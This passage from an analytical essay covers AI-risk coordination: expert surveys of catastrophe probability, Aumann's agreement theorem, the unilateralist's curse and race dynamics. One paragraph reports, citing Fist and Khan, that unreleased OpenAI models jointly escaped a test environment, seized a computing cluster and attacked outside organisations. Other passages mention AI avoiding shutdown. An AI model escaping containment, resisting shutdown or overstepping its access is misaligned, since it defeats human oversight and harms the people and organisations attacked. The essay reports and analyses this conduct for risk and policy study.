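Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, as METR admits. There are fair reasons to do so. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models. It published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reached a conclusion that Anthropic had little reason to want. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the company's public risk report from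 August understated the acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but think the models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Even a rival who saw all the unredacted evidence might have reached a different estimate. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together.

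Companies and evaluators have also argued about this kind of secrecy more broadly. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish, partly because trade secrets overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Anthropic later softened its position. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a separate arrangement under which six METR employees work with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover. A rival could usefully learn from such an objection that something relevant is missing, but would still not know what to believe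 about the danger.

Hidden progress also makes promises harder to trust. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to a case where a firm sees its rival's internal capabilities only after a delay, when the rival deploys them. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks a pacing agreement build a larger lead before the other can respond, so cheating becomes more attractive. Each firm then has more reason to doubt the other, even if both are keeping the agreement.

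### What public statements make known

A joint public statement avoids the problem in the mail game because each signatory can see the others' names and knows that the others can see them too. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After that, no head of a major laboratory could plausibly think that the others had never considered the danger or would be embarrassed to hear it mentioned.

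The statement contained no probability, date or proposal. A developer who puts *p* at 1 per cent and one who puts it at 20 per cent could both sign it honestly, since even a 1 per cent chance of extinction is a good reason to make reducing the risk a global priority. Yet those two developers want different things, as the earlier example of a mixed pair showed. The signatures made the concern common knowledge, but people could not tell from them whether the signatories were in a deadlock, a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

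In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that society may need the option to buy time. It says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing progress. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

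This is the failure-to-act explanation, stated by people inside the race. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories came from nearly a dozen firms and included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. A researcher who had kept quiet for fear of being the only one could now find more than a thousand colleagues and competitors on a public list. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, feared the consequences or never seen the text, so the list does not show what share of the workforce wants a slower pace.

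A missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement. Sam Altman, for example, did not sign, but in an interview published the same day he said that companies may have to pace development to give society time to adapt. ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) reports his conditions that the arrangement must not feel like collusion among the laboratories or like regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules in their own favour. His hesitation seems to concern the form of an agreement more than the need for one.

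Signatures have another weakness, which the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 when he questioned whether talk alone can settle a stag hunt. In the worked example at 20 per cent, even a developer that has already decided to build does better if its rival holds back, so it would sign a statement in favour of restraint. A trustworthy rival would sign the same statement, so the signature does not show which of them will hold back. This applies more to chief executives than to ordinary employees, who have little to gain from misleading a competitor but do not decide whether their company builds.

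The July statement was also more modest than some of its signatories' comments suggest. Shivam points out in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that it did not call for a pause or propose slowing today's models. The Greek news site Infocom lists what a working system would still need: an agreed trigger for slowing down, someone to certify that everyone complies, and a rule for when the limits end. The missing trigger matters most for common knowledge. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that "at some point in the future" AI development may accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Every company could agree with that and still think, based on its own private threshold, that the point has not arrived. Amodei made his own view clearer when he called for a slower pace in September,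 but he could not learn from this where his competitors had set their thresholds.

A statement by employees of American companies also could do little about Bessent's doubt. It showed Chinese leaders that many people at the leading American laboratories want the option of slowing down, but not whether the US government does too. It also gave the US government no new information about what China would do.

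## Why informed people disagree about the harm from AI

The ten executives at the imagined dinner could make plans after speaking up because they turned out to agree. If five had put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and five at 20 per cent, speaking up would only have shown how much they disagreed, and AI experts are at least that divided.

### How far apart the estimates are

The best-known figures come from a recurring survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace at the research group AI Impacts. In 2023, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. Kauk reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) that the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk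 also asked 241 language models the question. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent ranged only from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, so people who ask chatbots about the danger will hear far more agreement than exists among researchers.

Some critics doubt the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the survey used four different wordings, and that none gave a median below 5 per cent. This makes it unlikely that one loaded phrase produced the result, but it doesn't rule out bias from people like Dietterich declining to answer. Of about 20,000 researchers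 invited, 2,778 took part. The result can depend heavily on who answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5 per cent on a very similar question before the event began.

Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported an earlier survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013, four groups of experts put the chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity at about one in three. "Badly" covers much more than extinction, so the fall to 5 per cent doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

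Newer surveys define the harm more exactly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of 339 experts, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

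| Progress in AI | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two experts who give estimates of 2 and 10 per cent may therefore agree about how dangerous rapid progress would be and disagree only about whether it will happen. The panel also broadly agreed about smaller disasters. The median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put the chance at 70 per cent.

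Experts seem to stay divided over the worst outcomes even after hearing each other's reasons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's anonymous answers and arguments and could revise their own. On average they gave a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. That is far above the other panel's 1 per cent, but here a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, a $100 billion loss or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts rated only risks in their own specialities, and some had volunteered, which may have raised the figures. Most expected substantial harm, but they still differed sharply over how likely a catastrophe was.

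### Aumann's theorem and its conditions

Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two ideal reasoners start with the same beliefs, and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and never share it.

Suppose laboratories A and B both initially see a 20 per cent chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. Each runs its own test, which raises an alarm 80 per cent of the time if the model is dangerous and 20 per cent of the time if it is safe. A's test raises an alarm, so A's estimate rises to 50 per cent. B's test does not, so B's estimate falls to about 6 per cent. The laboratories then exchange only these two numbers. Each can work out the other's test result from its estimate. The two results cancel out, and both laboratories return to 20 per cent.

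To prove this in general, let C stand for everything that is common knowledge between A and B. A might have any of several pieces of private information consistent with C, but A's estimate must be the same for all of them, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability of danger given C alone is an average of these identical estimates, so it equals A's estimate. The same is true for B. If A and B started with the same beliefs, they assign danger the same probability given C, so their estimates are equal.

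The first condition, identical starting beliefs, is the most likely to fail. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this assumption problematic in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose A starts with a 20 per cent estimate that the model is dangerous, as before, but B starts at 1 per cent. If both tests raise alarms and the laboratories share the results, A rises to 80 per cent and B only to about 14, though neither has made a mistake. B would need four alarms to conclude that the model was probably dangerous, and A would then be over 98 per cent sure. Shared evidence would eventually bring their estimates together, but AI developers may have to decide before they have much of it.

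The theorem also requires honest estimates to be common knowledge. Executives rarely meet this condition because they quote figures for different events and have reasons to suspect each other of exaggerating. Finally, each person must trust the other's reasoning. Someone who thinks worried researchers are too easily swayed by clever arguments will learn little from hearing that they are worried.

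Some people may not have a single number to share. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one face and may have stars on three others. One person might say that the chance of rolling a star is one in six, counting only the known star, and another might say four in six, counting every face that could have one, even though both know the same things about the die. Some of the spread in *p* may likewise come from differences in how people turn ignorance into a percentage.

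### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worried experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from the main threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months neither had changed the other's views much, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025).

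Some readers thought the two sides had not talked enough, so the institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation which funded the study. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31. The two groups debated online, and each person held regular video calls with someone from the other side.

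Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even at the end, the most worried sceptic gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the other group. The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap can't be generalised to experts as a whole. The lack of movement is more informative, because these people saw each other's estimates and could summarise each other's arguments well. That is about as close to Aumann's second condition as a real debate is likely to get. The participants' differences must therefore come mainly from their starting beliefs or from how far they trusted each other's reasoning.

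#### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might explain the gap. One of the best was whether the evaluator METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen after 2030.

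Much of the dispute about whether AI will be disastrous is about timing. Both the worried group and the sceptics thought there was around a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the worried group saw a 40 per cent chance of very bad outcomes from AI, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, and the sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance.

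The groups also differed over how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points, so the groups did not meet Aumann's first condition. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and expected something similar once AI was far more capable than people. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

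Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. Their estimates of harm therefore included a forecast about coordination. If an expert says 2 per cent because they expect governments to step in, and governments then cite the 2 per cent as a reason not to act, the estimate no longer applies. It is also harder to tell whether restraint is missing because people disagree about the harms or because they fail to act on shared views, since people who expect coordination to succeed will report less danger.

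#### What has happened since

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given what actually happened an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

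This should make people somewhat more doubtful of the sceptics' timelines. However, the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. A person's accuracy was also not clearly related to their view of long-term risk. And being wrong about how quickly AI would learn mathematics is different from being wrong about what a very capable AI would do.

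Evidence of the kind sceptics asked for has started to appear. In an essay for the blog Noahpinion, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, recount how unreleased OpenAI models worked together in July 2026 to break out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations. A sceptic who said in 2023 that demonstrations would matter should now be more worried, although the incident does not show that AI can survive and spread by itself.

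### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), sets out the best-developed sceptical position. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. They describe today's AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how people should treat it, and a reader can accept one of these parts of their thesis without the others.

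The prediction depends on the difference between inventing something and using it. In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates new methods from the products built on them, and both from the later stages in which people adopt the products and change how they work. A better model may appear overnight, but a hospital still has to test it, train staff and decide who is liable for its mistakes. On this view, society will have years to notice and fix problems.

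The main rival picture is *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same month, April 2025. Its writers expect AI to transform the world within a decade, with progress speeding up sharply around the time AI systems take over AI research. That November, Kapoor and other contributors from both teams set out their shared views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI will mostly behave like an ordinary tool until strong AGI arrives, if it ever does. They also expected AI to reach the top of existing benchmarks by about 2028 but still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029.

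Like the 22 forecasters, they therefore disagree about what happens after the period in which their predictions overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, warns that a middle ground is hard to find and that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand the other. The same news can support both worldviews. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up fits the predictions in *AI 2027*, but Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it and still say that hospitals and factories will change at their own pace.

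But the argument from slow adoption is much stronger for the economy than for catastrophe. A model could escape from a laboratory, or help someone design a virus, before any hospital has bought it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI system can do only as much harm as its access allows, and that people can restrict access with familiar security measures. The central factual question is then whether such measures will work against systems more capable than the people applying them. The July escape counts against relying on them, although it involved a company's own test environment, which better engineering might have secured.

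### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

One way to test whether two people disagree about facts is to ask each what they would do if the other's estimate were right. If they would then choose the same policy, their dispute is factual. Fist and Khan think this is true of some of the argument over pacing, because the two sides expect different amounts of AI research to become automated. They suggest agreeing on concrete thresholds in advance, since people who think a threshold will never be crossed lose little by accepting a rule that applies only after it is crossed.

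Sometimes a large factual disagreement makes no difference to policy. One sceptic in the forecasting project wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity called for the same response as a 25 per cent chance. These sceptics disagreed with the worried group about nearly everything the project measured, but might have supported the same treaty.

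Saeri and colleagues found that their experts' disagreements about who was vulnerable to AI were largely factual, while those about who was responsible were largely moral. More data could show which industries an AI failure would hit hardest, but people would still need to make a moral judgment about how much blame belongs to a company that only supplied the computing power.

The dispute over present and future harms mixes disagreements about values with disagreements about facts. Suppose three people all want governments to concentrate on discrimination, fraud and lost jobs instead of extinction. The first cares more about people suffering now than about people who may suffer later. The second cares equally about both but thinks extinction extremely unlikely. The third takes the danger seriously but thinks any law passed today would aim at the wrong target. This is how a review on Jotwell,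 a site where legal scholars discuss new work, summarises Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the stronger safety laws. Only the first disagrees about values with those who fear extinction, and only the second would change policy on learning that extinction was likely. To change position, the third would need to see a law that would still make sense when the danger arrived.

Even people who agree on *p* have to make a value judgement about which mistake they would rather risk. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that drastic measures against superintelligence would do serious harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Someone who fears extinction may accept that risk because a society can repeal a bad law but can't recover from extinction.

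### How far interests shape belief

Rosenberg and colleagues also wondered how much of the disagreement came from arguments and how much from motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence less strictly when it supports what they want to believe. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people adopt a conclusion they like only if they can build a reasonable-looking case for it. That is easy with AI, because no superintelligence yet exists that could prove them wrong.

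*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, describes an experiment in which pairs of students read the file of a real lawsuit over a road accident and then tried to settle it, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. They also guessed what the judge had awarded. When students knew their roles before reading, plaintiffs expected much larger awards than defendants did, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap in expected awards shrank and just 6 per cent failed to settle. Since the roles were random, the students' interests must have caused the gap. Much of the apparent disagreement about the facts in the pairs that failed to settle therefore came from the bargaining situation.

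Researchers can't randomly assign people to jobs at AI companies, so the influence of interests on beliefs is much harder to detect there. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. The average was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. Industry and academia differed little, though one would expect a wide gap between them if money were the main influence. The safety researchers' much lower average could come from selection, since people who fear catastrophe are more likely to choose safety work. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers and 18 people from industry, and few engineers have as much at stake as a chief executive.

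Field found that experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The first group also knew less about safety research. Nearly two-thirds of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to share some intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Perhaps these experts would worry more if they had read the arguments, or perhaps they had not read them because the danger seemed far-fetched. The sceptical forecasters spent 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their views, which suggests that reading alone would not end the disagreement.

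#### Doubt that companies produce on purpose

Someone who reasons from a motive still believes the conclusion, whereas the tobacco companies spread doubt they did not share. In late 1953, with evidence mounting that smoking caused lung cancer, their executives met in New York and agreed on a joint campaign. The following month they published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in hundreds of newspapers, questioning the evidence and promising to fund research. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) how the industry kept the question looking open for decades. A 1969 memo on the strategy from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson included the line "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a US federal judge ruled that the companies had defrauded the public about the dangers of smoking.

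In public, the leaders of frontier developers have mostly acknowledged the danger rather than cast doubt on it. Dario Amodei's 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" is five times the median researcher's estimate for extinction or something similar, although it may cover milder outcomes. A company could still raise false doubts about a particular model while its leader talked freely about the distant future. METR's finding that Anthropic's August risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating fits that pattern, but it also fits an honest misjudgement. The tobacco companies were exposed because their internal records differed from their public statements. Similar evidence against an AI company would be documents in which staff reported a danger that the company then told regulators it had not found.

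#### Whether talk of danger serves the companies

Others accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger. They argue that warnings of catastrophe make a product sound powerful and may lead to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. David Sacks made this charge against Anthropic while advising the White House. The charge resurfaced in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw his remarks as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares at a company valuation of up to $2 trillion.

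Marketing explains little of the fear in general. Hubinger was backing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent and has no company to promote. However, a company may still choose to publicise sincere beliefs that are good for its business.

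Worried people outside the companies can have motives too. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster would lose little by raising their estimate from 0.1 to 2 per cent. Superforecasters have a reputation for caution to protect, but neither side in that project stood to make a fortune from its answer. Since their estimates still differed by more than a factor of a hundred, financial interest probably isn't the main reason experts disagree. It could matter much more among the few executives who decide what to build.

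Better evidence would come from tracking people's estimates when their interests change and the facts do not. Companies or outside researchers could record new employees' estimates of *p* before they receive shares, ask again a year later, and compare them with similar people who turned down the job. If those who joined became less worried and the others did not, that would point to motivated reasoning. If a company were using fear as marketing, its private estimates would be lower than its public ones, and it would support strict rules for its rivals while resisting any that slowed its own work.

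## How the least worried actor can decide for everyone

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, expecting them to provide some hunting and do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg use the case in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate how the most optimistic person decides for everyone when any member of a group can act alone and they disagree about whether acting would do good. The problem gets worse as more people gain the power to act.

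The unilateralist's curse can arise even when every actor wants what is best for all and the step has the same value whoever takes it. In the model, each actor's estimate of that value contains a random error, as likely to be too low as too high. The average estimate may be very accurate, but the highest one determines what happens, and it tends to exceed the true value by more as the group grows. The winner's curse in auctions is similar, in that the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much.

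Suppose the step would in fact do harm, and each of *N* actors independently has a probability *q* of wrongly judging it worthwhile. They all hold back with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

If *q* is 10 per cent, this probability is 41 per cent for five actors and 65 per cent for ten. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 12 companies, including Anthropic, with published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from their models. If all 12 could take the step, the probability would be 72 per cent.

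In the earlier pair, with estimates of 1 and 20 per cent, the less worried developer drew the other into a race. Here the least worried actor can cause harm even if all the others hold back. The optimist need not be foolish for this to happen. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. He may be right, but if he were wrong and could act alone, other people's caution would not prevent the harm.

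A 10 per cent chance of each developer wrongly going ahead (*q*) may be too low for AI, because most of the people who fear it most never started AI companies. If each of five developers had a 40 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, at least one would do so 92 per cent of the time.

### When the actors make the same mistakes

The formula assumes independent errors, but AI developers read the same papers, hire from one another and run similar safety tests. Suppose that half the time all the actors share one judgement, and otherwise they judge independently. Each still has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong.

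| Chance that a harmful step goes ahead | Independent judgements | Shared half the time | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five actors can take it | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| Any one of ten actors can take it | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| Five actors take a majority vote | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10% |

Correlated judgments weaken the curse, since ten actors who think alike are no more likely to include a reckless one than a single actor is to be reckless. They also make voting a weaker remedy, because a vote among five actors almost eliminates the error if they judge independently but repeats it if they share a blind spot.

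A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* argues that if most people take their opinion from the same guru, their agreement is worth little more than the guru's opinion, and a minority who reached the opposite view independently may be better evidence. An actor that disagrees with everyone else should therefore ask how many of them formed their judgements independently.

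### The principle of conformity

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that someone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough that the curse would disappear if everyone did the same. They call this the principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it.

The actors can begin by sharing their evidence and reasoning, but this may be slow, and they may not know who else could take the step. Sometimes the information is dangerous to share, as Anthropic said of the evidence it redacted from METR's report. People can also still disagree after long discussion, as the sceptics and worried experts did after eight weeks.

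An actor can also correct its own judgement without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if all the others hold back, because otherwise someone else will go ahead with the project anyway. It should therefore ask what it would believe if everyone else had decided against the project. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of five actors judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. One of them thinks the project is good. If the other four independently think it is bad, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is bad. If those four all relied on a single report, their opinions would count as one, and the odds would be even.

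Bostrom and his co-authors calculate how much more cautious each actor should be as the number of actors grows, when their estimates are continuous. In their example, the project's true value and each actor's error both have a standard deviation of 1, and the average project is worth nothing. An actor deciding alone should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. The threshold for each actor rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four. Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that real people could often do this calculation, because a project's value rarely comes as a single number and few people reason so well about their own errors.

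The paper's remaining approach, "comply in action, defy in thought," changes who decides without asking anyone to change their beliefs. Even a rule that only the tallest actor may decide would lift the curse, because height is unrelated to optimism. More sensibly, the actors could defer to existing laws, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go and act accordingly. National laws are not enough for a technology that many countries can build, because the most permissive country then decides.

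It is not obvious who should vote. A vote among those able to build a technology leaves out anyone who gave up that ability because they thought the technology too dangerous, which tilts the result towards building. It also leaves out the people who would suffer if things went wrong. But it may seem unfair to give a vote to a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result.

#### Lone actors who turned out to be right

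*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* objects that many people in history did great good by defying the majority, including Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. It argues that a general habit of deference would further slow progress. Bostrom and his co-authors discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought he should not leak them, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret.

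They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that a wider electorate might have sided with Ellsberg. They also accept that independent action may have done more good than harm overall, because past societies discouraged it so strongly. A commenter on the post adds that Ellsberg's case violates the model's main assumption, because many of those who kept the papers secret were involved in what the papers revealed and so were not neutral judges of the common good.

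How much the curse matters depends largely on what happens after someone goes ahead. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The chemist should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Entrepreneurs can likewise pursue ideas that most people think worthless, and society gains from the few that work. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious where there are no such safeguards, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He wrote that future AI would be all three.

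### When a veto is worse

One remedy for the unilateralist's curse is to require everyone's consent, but this gives the decision to the most pessimistic actor. In an example from the Effective Altruism Forum's *The Unilateralist's Curse*, one fund manager blocks a proposal that the other nine like. If each of the ten managers wrongly rejects a good proposal 10 per cent of the time, the fund will reject 65 per cent of good proposals under this rule.

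The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, worked out when each error costs more. They compare two reviewers under two rules, one in which either can approve a project and one in which both must. The rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree, so the better rule depends on whether a project that splits them is worth doing on average. Let *a* be the share of projects that are good, *G* the gain from a good one and *B* the loss from a bad one. If a reviewer approves a good project with probability *g* and a bad one with probability *b*, requiring both approvals is better when

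*aGg*(1 − *g*) < (1 − *a*)*Bb*(1 − *b*).

If the reviewers are equally good at recognising good and bad projects, a split decision gives them no new information, so their estimate of the chance of catastrophe stays the same. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good, a split project is worth doing only if that initial chance was below 10 per cent. The temptation to build alone in Papenhausen's model ends at the same threshold, because both calculations weigh the same gain against the same loss.

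Larger groups can choose a rule between these extremes, and *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) studies how much consensus is best. If five independent reviewers are each right 90 per cent of the time, and a project is as likely to be bad as good before they review it, the number of approvals they should require depends on how large the possible loss is compared with the gain.

| Loss from a bad project, as a multiple of the gain from a good one | Approvals needed |
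|---|---|
| Less than 1/729 | 1 of 5 |
| 1/729 to 1/9 | 2 of 5 |
| 1/9 to 9 | 3 of 5 |
| 9 to 729 | 4 of 5 |
| 729 to 59,049 | 5 of 5 |

Letting anyone go ahead alone makes sense here only when mistakes do very little harm. At Papenhausen's higher ratio of 99, four approvals are enough, and requiring a fifth would block too many good projects. But if all five reviewers relied on the same test, their approvals would count as one. Even unanimous support would then not justify a project whose possible loss was more than nine times its possible gain.

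A wrongly blocked project can often be restarted later, which favours the veto when going ahead could cause an irreversible disaster. But delay can also do harm, since, as Bostrom argues, some people will die if better medicine doesn't arrive in time.

The least worried AI developer may be able both to build without anyone's consent and to spoil a pause that works only if everyone joins. If five developers each independently have a 90 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all five join is only 59 per cent. If a rule requires unanimous agreement before anyone slows down, the most optimistic developer can refuse and keep building, and its refusal also means that no one else has to slow down.

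### The saviour trap

So far it has not mattered who takes the step, but in AI the people involved often care a great deal, because each thinks the technology would be safer in their own hands. David Tan calls the result the saviour's trap in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

Ruin no longer cancels out if the risk depends on which state deploys AGI first. Suppose A thinks its own AGI would carry a 20 per cent risk and B's a 30 per cent risk. With a deployment cost of 1 and a loss from ruin of 9, as before, A's gain from going first instead of second is

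0.8*V* − 1 + 9 × (0.3 − 0.2).

Tan calls the last term, worth 0.9, the saviour premium. Without it, A would go first only if AGI were worth more than 1.25 to it. The premium lowers that threshold to 0.125, which greatly widens the suicide region. The premium also grows with the loss from ruin, so A hurries more when it fears a worse catastrophe. If that loss were 90, the premium would be 9, and A would rush to deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it.

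B may believe the same about A. They cannot both be right, but the lawsuit experiment in the previous section suggests how easily two sides can honestly come to favour themselves. Tan's model also has risk falling exponentially as safety research continues. If a full programme of research would reduce A's risk to 20 per cent, cutting the programme by a quarter would leave it at 30 per cent. A would then have lost its whole advantage over B in order to arrive first.

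Tan describes the trap as a form of the unilateralist's curse, but in the curse, the actor who goes ahead is the one who thinks the step safest. An actor in the trap may take a step it thinks is terrible to stop someone worse from taking it. In the example, A expects to lose about 2.7 by deploying when AGI is worth 0.125, and would much prefer that nobody deployed. Evidence that B would stop, or is as careful as A, would remove the premium.

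#### The reasons companies give

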